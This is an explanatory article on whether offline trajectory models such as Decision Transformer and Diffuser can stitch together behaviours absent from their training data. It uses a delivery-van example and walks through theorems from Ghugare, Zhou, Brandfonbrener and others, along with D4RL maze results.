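# Whether offline trajectory models generalise to behaviours absent from their training data

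## What offline trajectory models learn and what their data can lack

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out while it learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error: the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that trial and error is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine, whereas a program that learns from logs can use large amounts of existing data. However, if the logs leave something out, the program cannot gather the missing information itself.

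In 2021 researchers began training transformers, the type of network behind language models, on logs of this kind. A year later they did the same with diffusion models, which had until then mostly generated images. The resulting offline trajectory models learn what recorded behaviour looks like, and a user then gives them a goal to reach or a score to earn. If a recording shows the behaviour the user wants, the model has an example to imitate. It is much less clear what happens when the parts of that behaviour appear in several recordings but no single recording shows all of it.

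### The basic terms, with a delivery van

Suppose a delivery firm keeps logs of its vans' routes in one town. One van drove from the harbour through the market square to the school. Another drove from the mill through the same square to the hospital. Nobody has driven from the harbour to the hospital, but a person who read both logs could easily work out the route.

The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the van's position. An *action* is a choice the driver makes, such as a left turn. Many problems also assign a number to each step, called the *reward*, which here is −1 for every minute on the road. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode from start to finish, including its states, actions and any rewards. The *return-to-go* at any point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so a van with twelve minutes still to drive has a return-to-go of −12.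 A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A policy can also take as input a *goal* g, which is a state the van has to reach, and is then written π(a | s, g). The *support* of the dataset is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that it covers.

The standard mathematical setting, which Levine and colleagues lay out, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption justifies joining two drives at the square, since a van there can follow the second log to the hospital whether it came from the mill or the harbour.

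### Copying the action that led to an outcome

The simplest way to learn from a log is plain behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output the recorded action in each state and ignores where the action led. Outcome-conditioned cloning also gives the network an outcome that came later in the trajectory. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps: collect trajectories, label each state with the outcome achieved there, then relabel each state with a later outcome. The outcome is usually a state, but it can also be a reward or a description in words.

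Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, write the training objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s, g)\big]$$

where E stands for the average over training examples, each made of a state s, an action a and a goal g from the dataset. In words: make the recorded action as probable as possible, on average, given the state and the goal. The important detail is where g comes from. To build one training example, the program picks a trajectory at random, picks a state and its action from that trajectory, and then takes as the goal a random state from *later in the same trajectory*. The harbour drive therefore yields examples such as "at the harbour, heading for the square, turn left" and "at the harbour, heading for the school, turn left". It never yields one that pairs the harbour with the hospital, since the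 hospital does not come later in that log. When a user asks for that trip, the network will still output some action, and the action may even be right. But nothing in the objective required it to be, and Eysenbach and colleagues proved that cloning of this kind does not in general maximise reward.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning goes about it differently. It learns a value function, an estimate V(s) of the return-to-go from each state, and moves each estimate towards

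$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

that is, the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number no larger than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Monte Carlo learning uses the total that the trajectory really earned instead of the estimate V(s_{t+1}). As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the Monte Carlo target needs the entire episode, while the TD target is available after every single step.

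TD updates can pass information from one log to another. Suppose the hospital is the goal, each minute of travel has a reward of −1, and γ is 1. In the mill log, the van took five minutes to get from the square to the hospital, so the value of the square settles at −5, provided the update takes the better of the two recorded turns there. In the harbour log, the TD target one minute before the square is therefore −1 + (−5) = −6, and one minute earlier it is −7. If the harbour is ten minutes from the square, its value ends at −15, although nobody made the trip from the harbour to the hospital. A Monte Carlo estimate from the harbour log provides no value for this trip, because that van finished at the school. Outcome-conditioned cloning has the same limitation.

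### Three founding models

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies outcome-conditioned cloning with the return as the outcome. The network takes the last K time steps, each as a triple of return-to-go, state and action, and outputs the next action (K was 30 for most of the Atari games they tried). The user chooses a target return to start, and after each action the program subtracts the reward just received and uses the remainder as the new target. One of their illustrations is close to the van example. They trained the model on random walks over a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step away from the goal node, then asked for the highest possible return and obtained shortest paths. They presented this as policy improvement without dynamic programming, the step-by-step passing back of values that TD learning relies on. But random walks on a small graph can include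 a short path by luck, so the illustration does not settle whether the model joined pieces of walks or copied a good whole path.

Later work points towards copying. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) used nine simulated-walking datasets in which all the reward came at the last step of each episode. They trained a small network by plain behaviour cloning, with no return input, on only the best tenth of the trajectories in each dataset. This beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. On several datasets the scores varied between training runs by more than that margin, so the result is safer to read as a tie than as a clear win. Even a tie counts against Decision Transformer, because the simpler method did as well without a return input. Omori and colleagues suggest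 that when reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go input does little more than mark trajectories as good or bad.

Trajectory Transformer, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021), predicts states and rewards as well as actions, so it can generate possible futures. It converts each state dimension, each action dimension and the reward into discrete tokens. With N state dimensions and M action dimensions, a trajectory of T steps becomes a string of T(N + M + 1) tokens, and the network learns to predict each token from those before it. The program searches the possible futures with beam search, a language-processing method that extends many partial sequences at once and keeps only the best few. To earn a high return, it keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted reward-to-go. To reach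 a goal, it puts the goal state at the front of the string so that every later prediction can use it. It then executes the first action and searches again. The reward-to-go predictions are Monte Carlo estimates of how well the logged behaviour did. Janner et al. noted that better value functions helped in the hardest tasks, where reward is rare.

Diffuser, introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022), generates all the steps of a plan together instead of from left to right. It represents a plan as a two-dimensional array in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. It starts with random noise and removes the noise over many rounds until a complete plan remains. After each round, the program overwrites the first column's state with the present state and, if there is a goal, the last column's state with the goal.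 The network fills in the middle, much as an image model fills a hole in a photograph. A separate network that predicts returns can steer the plan towards higher reward during noise removal. The program executes the first action, then plans again. The width of the noise array sets the horizon, the number of steps in the plan, and a user can change it after training. When trained only on straight-line trajectories, Diffuser produced V-shaped plans. Janner and colleagues attribute this to the network's small receptive field, which means that each round of noise removal only makes neighbouring steps consistent with each other.

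### Four ways a behaviour can be missing

"Absent from the data" covers several situations, and a model that copes with one may fail in another.

No single trajectory in the logs visits the harbour and then the hospital, although both places and every street between them appear in the logs. Ghugare and colleagues call success on such unseen pairings combinatorial generalisation, and they define its measure as the difference between a model's success rates on training pairs and test pairs of start and goal. The training pairs are drawn from the individual logs. The test pairs are drawn from the trips of a policy cloned from all the firm's logs pooled together, without a goal. At the square, this policy sometimes turns towards the school and sometimes towards the hospital, whatever direction the van came from, so a van that starts at the harbour will sometimes arrive at the hospital.

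A user can also ask for a return higher than any in the data. For example, the data might contain two trips from the harbour to the hospital by way of the square. One took 10 minutes to the square and 20 from there, and the other took 25 and then 5, so both have a return of −30. Combining the faster half of each would make a 15-minute trip, so a user might reasonably ask for a return of −15. Ghugare and colleagues built a test with this structure. One data-collecting policy always fetches one key and another policy fetches the other, each for a reward of 1, and the tester then asks for a return of 2.

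Training data often contains useful parts of the best trajectory but not the whole of it. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on scheduling, calculates the chance that random behaviour produces one complete best trajectory by multiplying together one over the number of available actions at each step. A driver who picks at random among three exits at each of twenty junctions has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of following any particular route, but is far more likely to follow useful parts of it.

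A model prompted with a higher return may not achieve it. Chen and colleagues reported that in some Atari games, including Seaquest, they could prompt Decision Transformer with returns above the best in the dataset, and took this as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate. The model's main Seaquest score was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100, so there was a lot of room to improve on the data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that too high a target may take the model outside the range of its training data.

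Suppose every logged trip in a town lasts less than fifteen minutes, and the goal is an hour away. The start and goal are again an unseen pairing, but connecting them may take five joins between logged trips instead of one. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) defines horizon generalisation as the property that a policy optimal for every pair of states closer together than some threshold is also optimal for all pairs, however far apart. The policy must therefore be optimal for short trips everywhere in the town, and a single poorly known district on the way breaks the guarantee.

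The last case is a state or action that appears in no recorded trajectory, so joining trajectories cannot supply it. For example, a bridge that opened yesterday is not in any driving log. Myers and colleagues' theory does not cover completely unseen states unless one adds assumptions about symmetries in the environment, such as that the new bridge behaves like the others. Similarly, if no driver ever took a certain turn, the logs contain no evidence about where it leads, and Bista concludes that no algorithm can reliably infer the consequences without further assumptions.

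### What "stitching" means

Researchers use "stitching" loosely to mean joining pieces of trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues found that the term covers three distinct abilities, all associated with TD learning.

TD learning can favour a rare good path over a common poor one. If a hundred vans took the ring road to the hospital and two took a quicker lane, a behaviour-cloning model given only the destination will mostly take the ring road. TD learning can favour the lane, and it can piece together more examples of that route from parts of other trips. The good path is already in the log, so the methods differ here in how much data they need.

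Another is the ability to evaluate a policy that nobody followed, improve on it, and evaluate the result. An example is a policy under which a van takes the best known turn at every junction. Ghugare and colleagues attribute this ability to Q-learning, the form of TD learning that assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next step. SARSA, a related form that averages over the actions a policy actually takes, lacks it.

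The remaining ability is to connect states that never occur together in one trajectory, as in the trip from the harbour to the hospital. More logs of the same kind do not remove the need for it. If harbour vans always go on to the school, even a million harbour logs will not include a trip to the hospital. Ghugare and colleagues narrowed their study to this ability, which is also the main subject here. From now on, stitching means producing a behaviour that joins parts of different trajectories and does not appear in any single one.

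### Shared waypoints and tests that leave the data

The two vans in the town crossed the same square, but real recordings rarely share an exact state. A positioning system accurate to the centimetre would record the vans at slightly different points, so their logs would have no state in common. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which keeps crossing its own track, with a fly in an empty room, which hardly ever does. Trajectories in a dataset likewise cross less often when it takes more numbers to describe a state.

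Bortkiewicz and his co-authors therefore distinguish two cases. In exact stitching, the data contains a trajectory from the start s to some waypoint w and another from the same w to the goal g, but none from s to g. In generalised stitching, one trajectory leads from s to a waypoint w′, another leads from a different waypoint w″ to g, and no waypoint belongs to both halves. The table of values in the van example works only for exact stitching. For generalised stitching, the model has to treat w′ and w″ as near enough to the same place, and whether it does depends on what the network has learned about similarity. Bortkiewicz and his co-authors studied agents that gather their own data during training, but both definitions refer only to what the data contains, so they also apply to fixed logs.

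The mismatch is a practical problem in medicine. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that joins the early part of one patient's record to the later part of another's where the two patients were in a similar condition. Clinical datasets can be so sparse, and the patients so different, that no two records have a similar enough condition to be joined this way.

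In a separate distinction, Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *closed* if solutions can stay on the support of the training data throughout, and *open* if they are likely to leave it. If the only sensible way from the harbour to the hospital runs through the square, the test is closed. If a quicker lane that appears in no log links the two roads, the test is open, because a good driver will tend to use it. A failure on an open test is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to join the pieces, or it may have joined them and then gone wrong in a state unlike anything in its training data.

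Whether a task needs exact or generalised stitching is independent of whether it is open or closed, as two tasks in their benchmark show. In both, an agent picks up boxes on a grid and carries them to target squares. In the first task, training always moves the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, and the test requires moving them to the diagonally opposite one. The quarter in between is a shared waypoint, so this is exact stitching. The task is also open, because an agent that leaves some boxes in that quarter and carries one ahead can create an arrangement absent from training. In the second task, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. There is no shared waypoint, so this is generalised stitching. The task is still closed, because the targets are part of the goal rather than the state, and the box arrangements are familiar from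 training. The diagonal task would become closed too if the training runs covered nearly every arrangement of boxes.

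## Why copying successful trajectories does not guarantee stitching

Outcome-conditioned cloning never trains on the trip from the harbour to the hospital. Neural networks often do well on unseen inputs, but Ghugare and colleagues proved that the usual guarantee for supervised learning does not extend to such trips, however many logs the firm collects. Other researchers have found related gaps when the outcome is a return, and when a good outcome was partly due to luck.

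### Many drivers and one cloned policy

Suppose the firm employs several drivers with different habits. Let h identify the driver, let p(h) be the share of trips driver h makes, and let β_h(a | s) be that driver's policy. For each trajectory, the firm picks a driver with probability p(h), and that driver completes the whole trip. The logs do not record who was driving. Ghugare and colleagues call h the context, which can also stand for different instructions, destinations or starting places.

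They measure how often a policy π visits a state with the discounted state occupancy,

$$p_+^{\pi}(g \mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p_t^{\pi}(g \mid s)$$

where p_t^π(g | s) is the probability that a van which starts at s and follows π is at g after exactly t steps. The discount γ must now be below 1, so early visits count for more than late ones. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all the states add up to 1. Averaging over starting states gives p_+^π(g), the overall occupancy of g.

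In each state, the goal-free policy cloned from the pooled logs copies each driver in proportion to that driver's share of the visits there:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

Lemma 3.1 in the paper, which restates a classic result, states that this one policy has the same overall occupancy as the whole team of drivers, so someone who knew only how often vans visited each place could not tell the two apart.

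The two differ in how they combine places into trips. A logged trip has the same driver from start to finish, whereas the clone in effect picks a new driver at every junction. In symbols, Ghugare and colleagues' measure of combinatorial generalisation is the average success on the clone's pairs minus the average success on the individual drivers' pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,s\sim p_+^{\beta}(s),\; g\sim p_+^{\beta}(g\mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\,h\sim p(h),\; s\sim p_+^{\beta_h}(s),\; g\sim p_+^{\beta_h}(g\mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]$$

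Here f(s, g) is the model's success rate when it starts at s and has to reach g. The score is zero if the model does equally well on both sets of pairs and negative if it fails on new pairings.

The two sets of pairs have different distributions for some teams of drivers (Lemma 4.1), and one small example is enough to prove this. If the distributions were always the same, this score would be zero for every model.

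### The five-state example

The example has the same structure as the two-van town. One driver starts at state 2 (the harbour), passes through state 3 (the square) and ends at state 5 (the school). The other starts at state 1 (the mill), also passes through state 3, and ends at state 4 (the hospital). Each makes half the trips, and a van that reaches state 4 or 5 stays there. At state 3, the first driver always goes up and the second always goes right, so the clone goes each way half the time.

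With γ = 0.9, the occupancies are as follows.

| | Logged trips | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| State 4 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| State 2, later state 5 | 0.0405 | 0.02025 |
| State 2, later state 4 | 0 | 0.02025 |
| State 1, later state 4 | 0.0405 | 0.02025 |
| State 1, later state 5 | 0 | 0.02025 |

The single-state rows agree, as Lemma 3.1 requires, and the rows for pairs do not. To get the clone's figure for the pair (2, 4), start with the occupancy of state 2, which is (1 − γ)/2 = 0.05. From there the clone reaches state 4 after two steps with probability one half and then stays, which contributes γ²/2 = 0.405. The product is γ²(1 − γ)/4, or 0.02025. (The last line of the printed proof has (1 − γ)²/4, which does not follow from the sum above it. Both expressions are greater than zero, so the lemma stands.)

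More trips by the same two drivers cannot change the zeros in the table. The standard guarantee for supervised learning covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. The pair (2, 4) has probability zero in that distribution, so a model can be completely wrong about it and still have the lowest possible training error.

TD learning can solve the same problem with the same logs. State 4 is the goal, so its value is fixed at 1. The value of state 5 is fixed at 0, and all other values start at 0. Moves earn no reward, so the target for each move is 0.9 times the value of the next state.

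1. The second driver's log contains the move from 3 to 4, whose target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first driver's log contains the move from 3 to 5, whose target is 0. The better of the two gives state 3 a value of 0.9.
2. The first driver's log also contains the move from 2 to 3, whose target is now 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. State 2 therefore gets a value of 0.81 for a goal that no van from state 2 has reached.

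A policy that follows these values goes up at state 2 and right at state 3, which is the missing trip. The result also holds if the update averages the two recorded moves at state 3 instead of taking the better one, which gives state 3 a value of 0.45 and state 2 a value of 0.405. This second value is also the clone's occupancy of state 4 from state 2, because averaging over the pooled moves amounts to evaluating the clone.

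### Asking for a return that no trajectory earned

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about cloning that takes a return as input. Both assume a deterministic environment and a dataset that contains every action in every state, so neither chance nor missing actions can explain the failure to stitch.

Their Theorem 2 covers models whose only inputs are the current state and return-to-go. The smallest version of the proof has one state, two time steps and two actions, left and right. There are two possible reward rules. Under rule A, right gives a reward of 1 on the first step and left gives 1 on the second. Under rule B, left gives 1 on both steps. All other moves give 0. Each dataset contains two trajectories, and each trajectory becomes two training examples.

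| Reward rule | Recorded actions | Example from step 1 | Example from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | return-to-go 1: left | return-to-go 1: left |
| A | right, right | return-to-go 1: right | return-to-go 0: right |
| B | left, right | return-to-go 1: left | return-to-go 0: right |
| B | right, left | return-to-go 1: right | return-to-go 1: left |

The two datasets come from different reward rules, but once the program has cut them into single steps, they contain the same examples, so any learning algorithm will treat them identically. The best possible return is 2 under both rules, but getting it requires going right first under rule A and left first under rule B. Suppose the user asks for 2 and the model goes left first with probability p. Its expected reward on that step is 1 − p under rule A and p under rule B. At least one of these is no more than one half, so the model's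 expected return must be at least half a point short of 2 under one of the rules.

The examples do not include the reward for each move. One could calculate it by subtracting the next step's return-to-go from the current one, but no example contains two consecutive steps. TD learning uses the reward for each move directly, so it would find the best policy under either rule.

Theorem 2 does not apply to a Decision Transformer, which takes a longer history as input. For their Theorem 3, Zhou and colleagues built a task with two consecutive choices, each between a move with a reward of 0 and a move with a reward of 1. One recorded trajectory has rewards of 0 and then 1, and the other has 1 and then 0, so both have a return of 1. At the first choice, the training data therefore contains the same state and return-to-go with two different actions, and the model minimises its error by giving each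 action a probability of one half. A user who knows that a return of 2 is possible then asks for 2, an input that never occurred in training.

Zhou and colleagues assume that a model given an unseen sequence behaves like a weighted mixture of its responses to dataset sequences that end in the same state. Under this assumption, the model picks each action half the time, because the only such sequence here is the starting state with a return-to-go of 1. Half its attempts begin with the action that gives a reward of 0, and its average return can be at most 1.5.

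The result depends heavily on this assumption. A real network might learn that higher targets tend to go with the move with a reward of 1 and extend this pattern to a target of 2. Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a new trajectory can be viewed as an interpolation between known ones, and that in most problems different states are largely unrelated. This defence is reasonable for a table of unrelated states but less convincing for a robot's joint angles, where nearby states usually call for similar actions. Theorem 2 does not need the assumption, so it is the stronger result, although it covers only models without memory.

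### When a high target return is enough

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, looked for conditions under which a high target does produce the best policy. Let f(s) be the target return that the program supplies in state s, let H be the number of steps in an episode, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

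- **Return coverage.** From every starting state s₁, the logged behaviour earns a return of exactly f(s₁) with probability at least α.
- **Near determinism.** For every state and action, the chance that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** The program lowers the target by each reward received, as in Decision Transformer, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state.

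With unlimited data, the policy's expected return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is 0 and so is the shortfall. A user who asks for the best achievable return will get it, as long as α is above 0. But α can then be above 0 for that target only if the logged behaviour sometimes produces a complete best trajectory, so the guarantee covers cases that don't require stitching.

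Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example of what happens otherwise, restated here with vans. The reward is 1 for reaching the hospital and 0 for anything else. Half the harbour vans drive to the square, where they always turn towards the school, and half go elsewhere. Vans from the mill always reach the hospital through the square. No harbour van has earned 1, so the model has no examples to copy if asked for 1 at the harbour. If asked for 0, it can copy the harbour vans, half of which go to the square. But a consistent target is still 0 at the square, so the model then copies the turn towards the school.

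The program could break the consistency rule and raise the target to 1 at the square. A model given only the current state would then turn towards the hospital and get there on half its attempts. A model also given the history would still have no relevant example, because no van from the harbour ever made that turn. So the longer memory that exempts Decision Transformer from Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 2 makes stitching harder here.

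Even when the data contains a best trajectory, it may be extremely rare. In another of their examples, an agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, each successful move earns a reward of 1, but the logged behaviour makes that move only a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, a successful move earns 0.5, and the logged behaviour makes it half the time. The frequency of a return of k is therefore proportional to 0.1^k on the better branch and 0.25^k on the worse one. For a return of 3, examples from the worse branch outnumber those from the better branch by about 16 to 1. Only returns above H/2, where H is the episode length, clearly identify the better branch, and these have a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps. TD learning does not require examples of these rare trajectories, only enough examples of the individual moves.

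### Copying luck

The near-determinism condition matters because a good outcome does not always follow from a good decision. With unlimited data, return-conditioned cloning learns

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{return}=f(s)\mid s,a)}{P(\text{return}=f(s)\mid s)}$$

which is the logged policy, reweighted by how often each action was followed by the target return. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but the logged behaviour chose it on only 10% of occasions, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and the behaviour chose it on the other 90%. The two actions then account for equal numbers of successes. A model asked for success will choose each half the time and succeed in 50% of its attempts, against 90% for the good action alone. This is one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples, and no other target helps, because the only other return in the data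 is failure.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a gambling example in which the model does worse than break even. A safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. The logged behaviour picks each of the three actions a third of the time. Among the episodes that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A model asked for 1 reproduces these proportions, and its average return is

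$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

Conditioning on a return of 1 excludes the losing episodes, which would have shown that the gamble was a mistake. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of random play in this environment, and its best average return over the targets they tried was −0.02. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a TD method that lowers its value estimates for actions the data does not support, earned the full 1.0.

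They also proved that, apart from outcomes that never occur in the data, a model that reads the whole history can reliably achieve an outcome if and only if knowing the outcome in advance gives no extra information about what the environment will do next. Winning a dice bet fails this test because knowing that the bet was won reveals how the dice fell. A final state can fail it too, so goal-conditioned cloning has the same weakness. The problem does not show up in many common benchmarks because their environments are deterministic or nearly so.

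Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that the group label does not help predict the next state. It then replaces each trajectory's own return with the average return of its group, so lucky and unlucky gambles are labelled with the same return. ESPER earned 1.0 on the gambling task. On a simplified version of the number puzzle *2048*, it won 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer and 70% for CQL. However, it does not add stitching. In a deterministic environment there is no luck to average out, so the ideal grouping puts each trajectory in its own group and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

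### How far the proofs reach

These worst-case counterexamples prove that the method fails for some environments and datasets, but they give little evidence of how often practitioners will encounter such cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulated a shop pricing perishable stock under random demand, so the near-determinism condition does not hold. The data came from a pricing policy that was already close to optimal. Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible return, and RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network without a transformer, earned 97.0%. Three TD methods with safeguards against unsupported actions earned about 92%.

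Rawat's result shows that return conditioning can work despite randomness. But plain behaviour cloning, which uses no target return, earned 96.8%, so most of the performance came from the data. When Rawat made the logged prices almost entirely random, the two return-conditioned methods dropped to 86%, while CQL stayed near 92%. None of these results required a model to join trajectories, so they don't change the stitching argument.

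A model may still succeed without a guarantee. The training data does not include the pair (2, 4), so a network that fits the data could still choose the correct move there. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers that differed only in their random seeds on a five-state problem much like the one above, and three of them made the unseen trip. Those three had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal, which happened to be correct. The other seven had learned to go right for this goal whatever the state. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct first move depended on the goal, all ten models failed.

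Brandfonbrener and colleagues found something similar in a simulated maze. RvS did almost as well as TD methods when most of the data from the starting area led towards the join, but failed once the researchers added trajectories that led away from it. Decision Transformer failed in both cases. In these small tests, the successes came from common behaviour in the data that happened to suit the task. Larger maze experiments test the same prediction under more realistic conditions.

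Another reply is that the choice of target is partly at fault. Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that return conditioning could not close the gap with dynamic programming. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, attribute the failure to the consistency rule. In their toy example, three recorded trajectories have returns of 75, 80 and 81. A model with a consistent target can at best repeat the one that earned 81, although combining parts of the trajectories would earn more. They drop the rule and, at every step, set the target to the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state onwards. They proved that this method, which uses no dynamic programming, does at least as well as any consistent target.

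"At least as well" can still be far from the best. In the harbour example, the highest return seen from the harbour is 0 and the highest seen from the square is 1. Liu and colleagues' method would therefore set off at random, make the right turn if it reached the square, and arrive at the hospital half the time. This is better than never arriving, but TD learning would arrive every time. Liu and colleagues also proved that a version of their method that looks several steps ahead can, with enough steps, find the best policy the data supports. In a random environment, the highest return seen from a state may also just be the result of luck.

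### The condition that TD learning needs

The TD calculation for the five-state example used a table, which can hold any set of values. Real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network has to approximate the values, and it may not be able to represent every intermediate result. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. One round of Q-learning replaces Q with

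$$(\mathcal{B}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where the average is over possible next states s′. *Realisability* means that the network can represent the final, correct Q. *Bellman completeness* asks for more: for every Q that the network can represent, it must also be able to represent 𝓑Q. A network can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second, in which case errors enter during learning even though the right answer was within reach. A larger network is not a sure cure either, because every new function it can represent brings a new 𝓑Q that it must represent as well.

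Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows how large the difference can be. They constructed a family of deterministic problems with 3u + 3 states, where u can be any whole number, and considered networks with one hidden layer. Whatever the value of u, two hidden neurons are enough for the correct Q, and sixteen are enough for an optimal return-conditioned policy. But if Q-learning starts from a network that outputs 0 everywhere, then after one round 𝓑Q is the reward function, which zigzags between odd and even states. Its slope changes at u − 2 places, and each neuron can account for at most two of them, so the network needs at least (u − 2)/2 neurons to represent it. For u = 160, that is at least 79 neurons.

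In their simulations, the sixteen-neuron policy was optimal for every u from 16 to 160, whereas Q-learning never beat a policy that always takes the same action, even with 4u neurons, far more than the theorem's minimum. Meeting that minimum does not guarantee success, so the theorem cannot fully explain these failures, and some of them may be due to the training procedure. The cause is also uncertain in a maze test where return conditioning averaged between 90 and 113 points and CQL never exceeded 38. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of Bellman completeness, but they did not measure its effect separately from other problems with TD training.

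In Rawat's pricing simulation, fitted Q-iteration, a basic offline form of Q-learning, earned only 24.7% of the best return. According to Rawat, the maximum in the update selects actions that the data barely covers and whose values the network has overestimated, and repeated updates compound the error. The error bounds for this method assume approximate Bellman completeness and broad coverage of states and actions.

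Theorem 1 does not show that return conditioning is better at stitching. Three quarters of the trajectories in its datasets come from the optimal policy, and the dataset in the maze test also contained the best route. When the data lacks such trajectories, Zhou and colleagues generate them with a learned model of the environment before applying return conditioning.

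## Results on D4RL mazes and OGBench

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) released simulated mazes with fixed training datasets, and for several years these provided most of the practical evidence on whether cloning can stitch. Outcome-conditioned cloning scored well on the mazes, which is surprising if it cannot stitch, but the data turned out to explain much of its success.

### The maze and kitchen tasks in D4RL

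Fu and colleagues designed several D4RL tasks to test stitching. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed goal in one of three mazes, called umaze, medium and large. To collect the data, they used a planner that picked a random goal and computed waypoints, and a simple controller that steered the ball along them. When the ball arrived, the planner picked another goal and the ball continued from there. The datasets contain between one and four million steps, depending on maze size.

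AntMaze uses the same layouts but replaces the ball with a four-legged robot, the "ant", which must also coordinate eight joints to walk. The ant receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In the basic umaze dataset, the ant heads from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The "diverse" datasets use random starts and goals, and the "play" datasets use hand-picked ones, which may not include the test goal.

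The kitchen task takes stitching out of the maze. A robot arm has to bring a kitchen into a desired state, for example with the microwave and the sliding cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the overhead light on. The data consists of human demonstrations, in three versions:

- **Complete:** the demonstrators do everything the task requires, in order.
- **Partial:** some of the data solves the whole task, so an agent could succeed by picking out the right parts and copying them.
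- **Mixed:** no trajectory solves the whole task, so the agent has to assemble it from several.

The mixed version comes closest to the trip from the harbour to the hospital. But the arm follows complicated paths that rarely meet, so Fu and colleagues note that an agent must also generalise to states it has never seen. This makes it an open test, in the terms Bortkiewicz and colleagues introduced later, and makes a failure harder to interpret than one in a maze.

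To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues put all results on one scale:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert, or the estimated maximum where there is no expert. The methods available in 2020 mostly did poorly on the maze and kitchen data, and most had trouble even with the ball in the large maze.

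### Why a good score proved little

A year later two groups reported that supervised learning could compete. Decision Transformer found shortest paths on a graph, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that it could combine pieces of experience. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of a plain feed-forward network, one conditioned on goals and the other on returns. In every group of D4RL tasks tested, at least one version performed about as well as the best of the earlier methods, which included some based on TD learning. Since Fu and colleagues had designed the mazes to require stitching, these results seemed to show that cloning could stitch after all.

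Some individual scores should have raised doubts. On the basic umaze task with the ant, the two versions of RvS scored 64.4 and 65.4, and plain behaviour cloning scored 54.6. In that dataset the ant always travels from a fixed start to one specific goal, so a model can succeed by copying whole trajectories. On the mixed kitchen data, the better version of RvS scored 60.3, but this is not clear evidence of stitching, because plain cloning scored 51.5 without being given any goal. The kitchen score gives credit for each of four items, so an agent can reach 50 by completing two of them without ever assembling the full sequence.

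Ghugare and colleagues then examined the maze data and found that most of the start-goal pairs in the test were already in the training distribution. The policies that collected the data travelled from certain regions of the maze to certain others, and the test draws its starts and goals from similar regions. Most of the test therefore uses the kinds of trip that the model saw in training.

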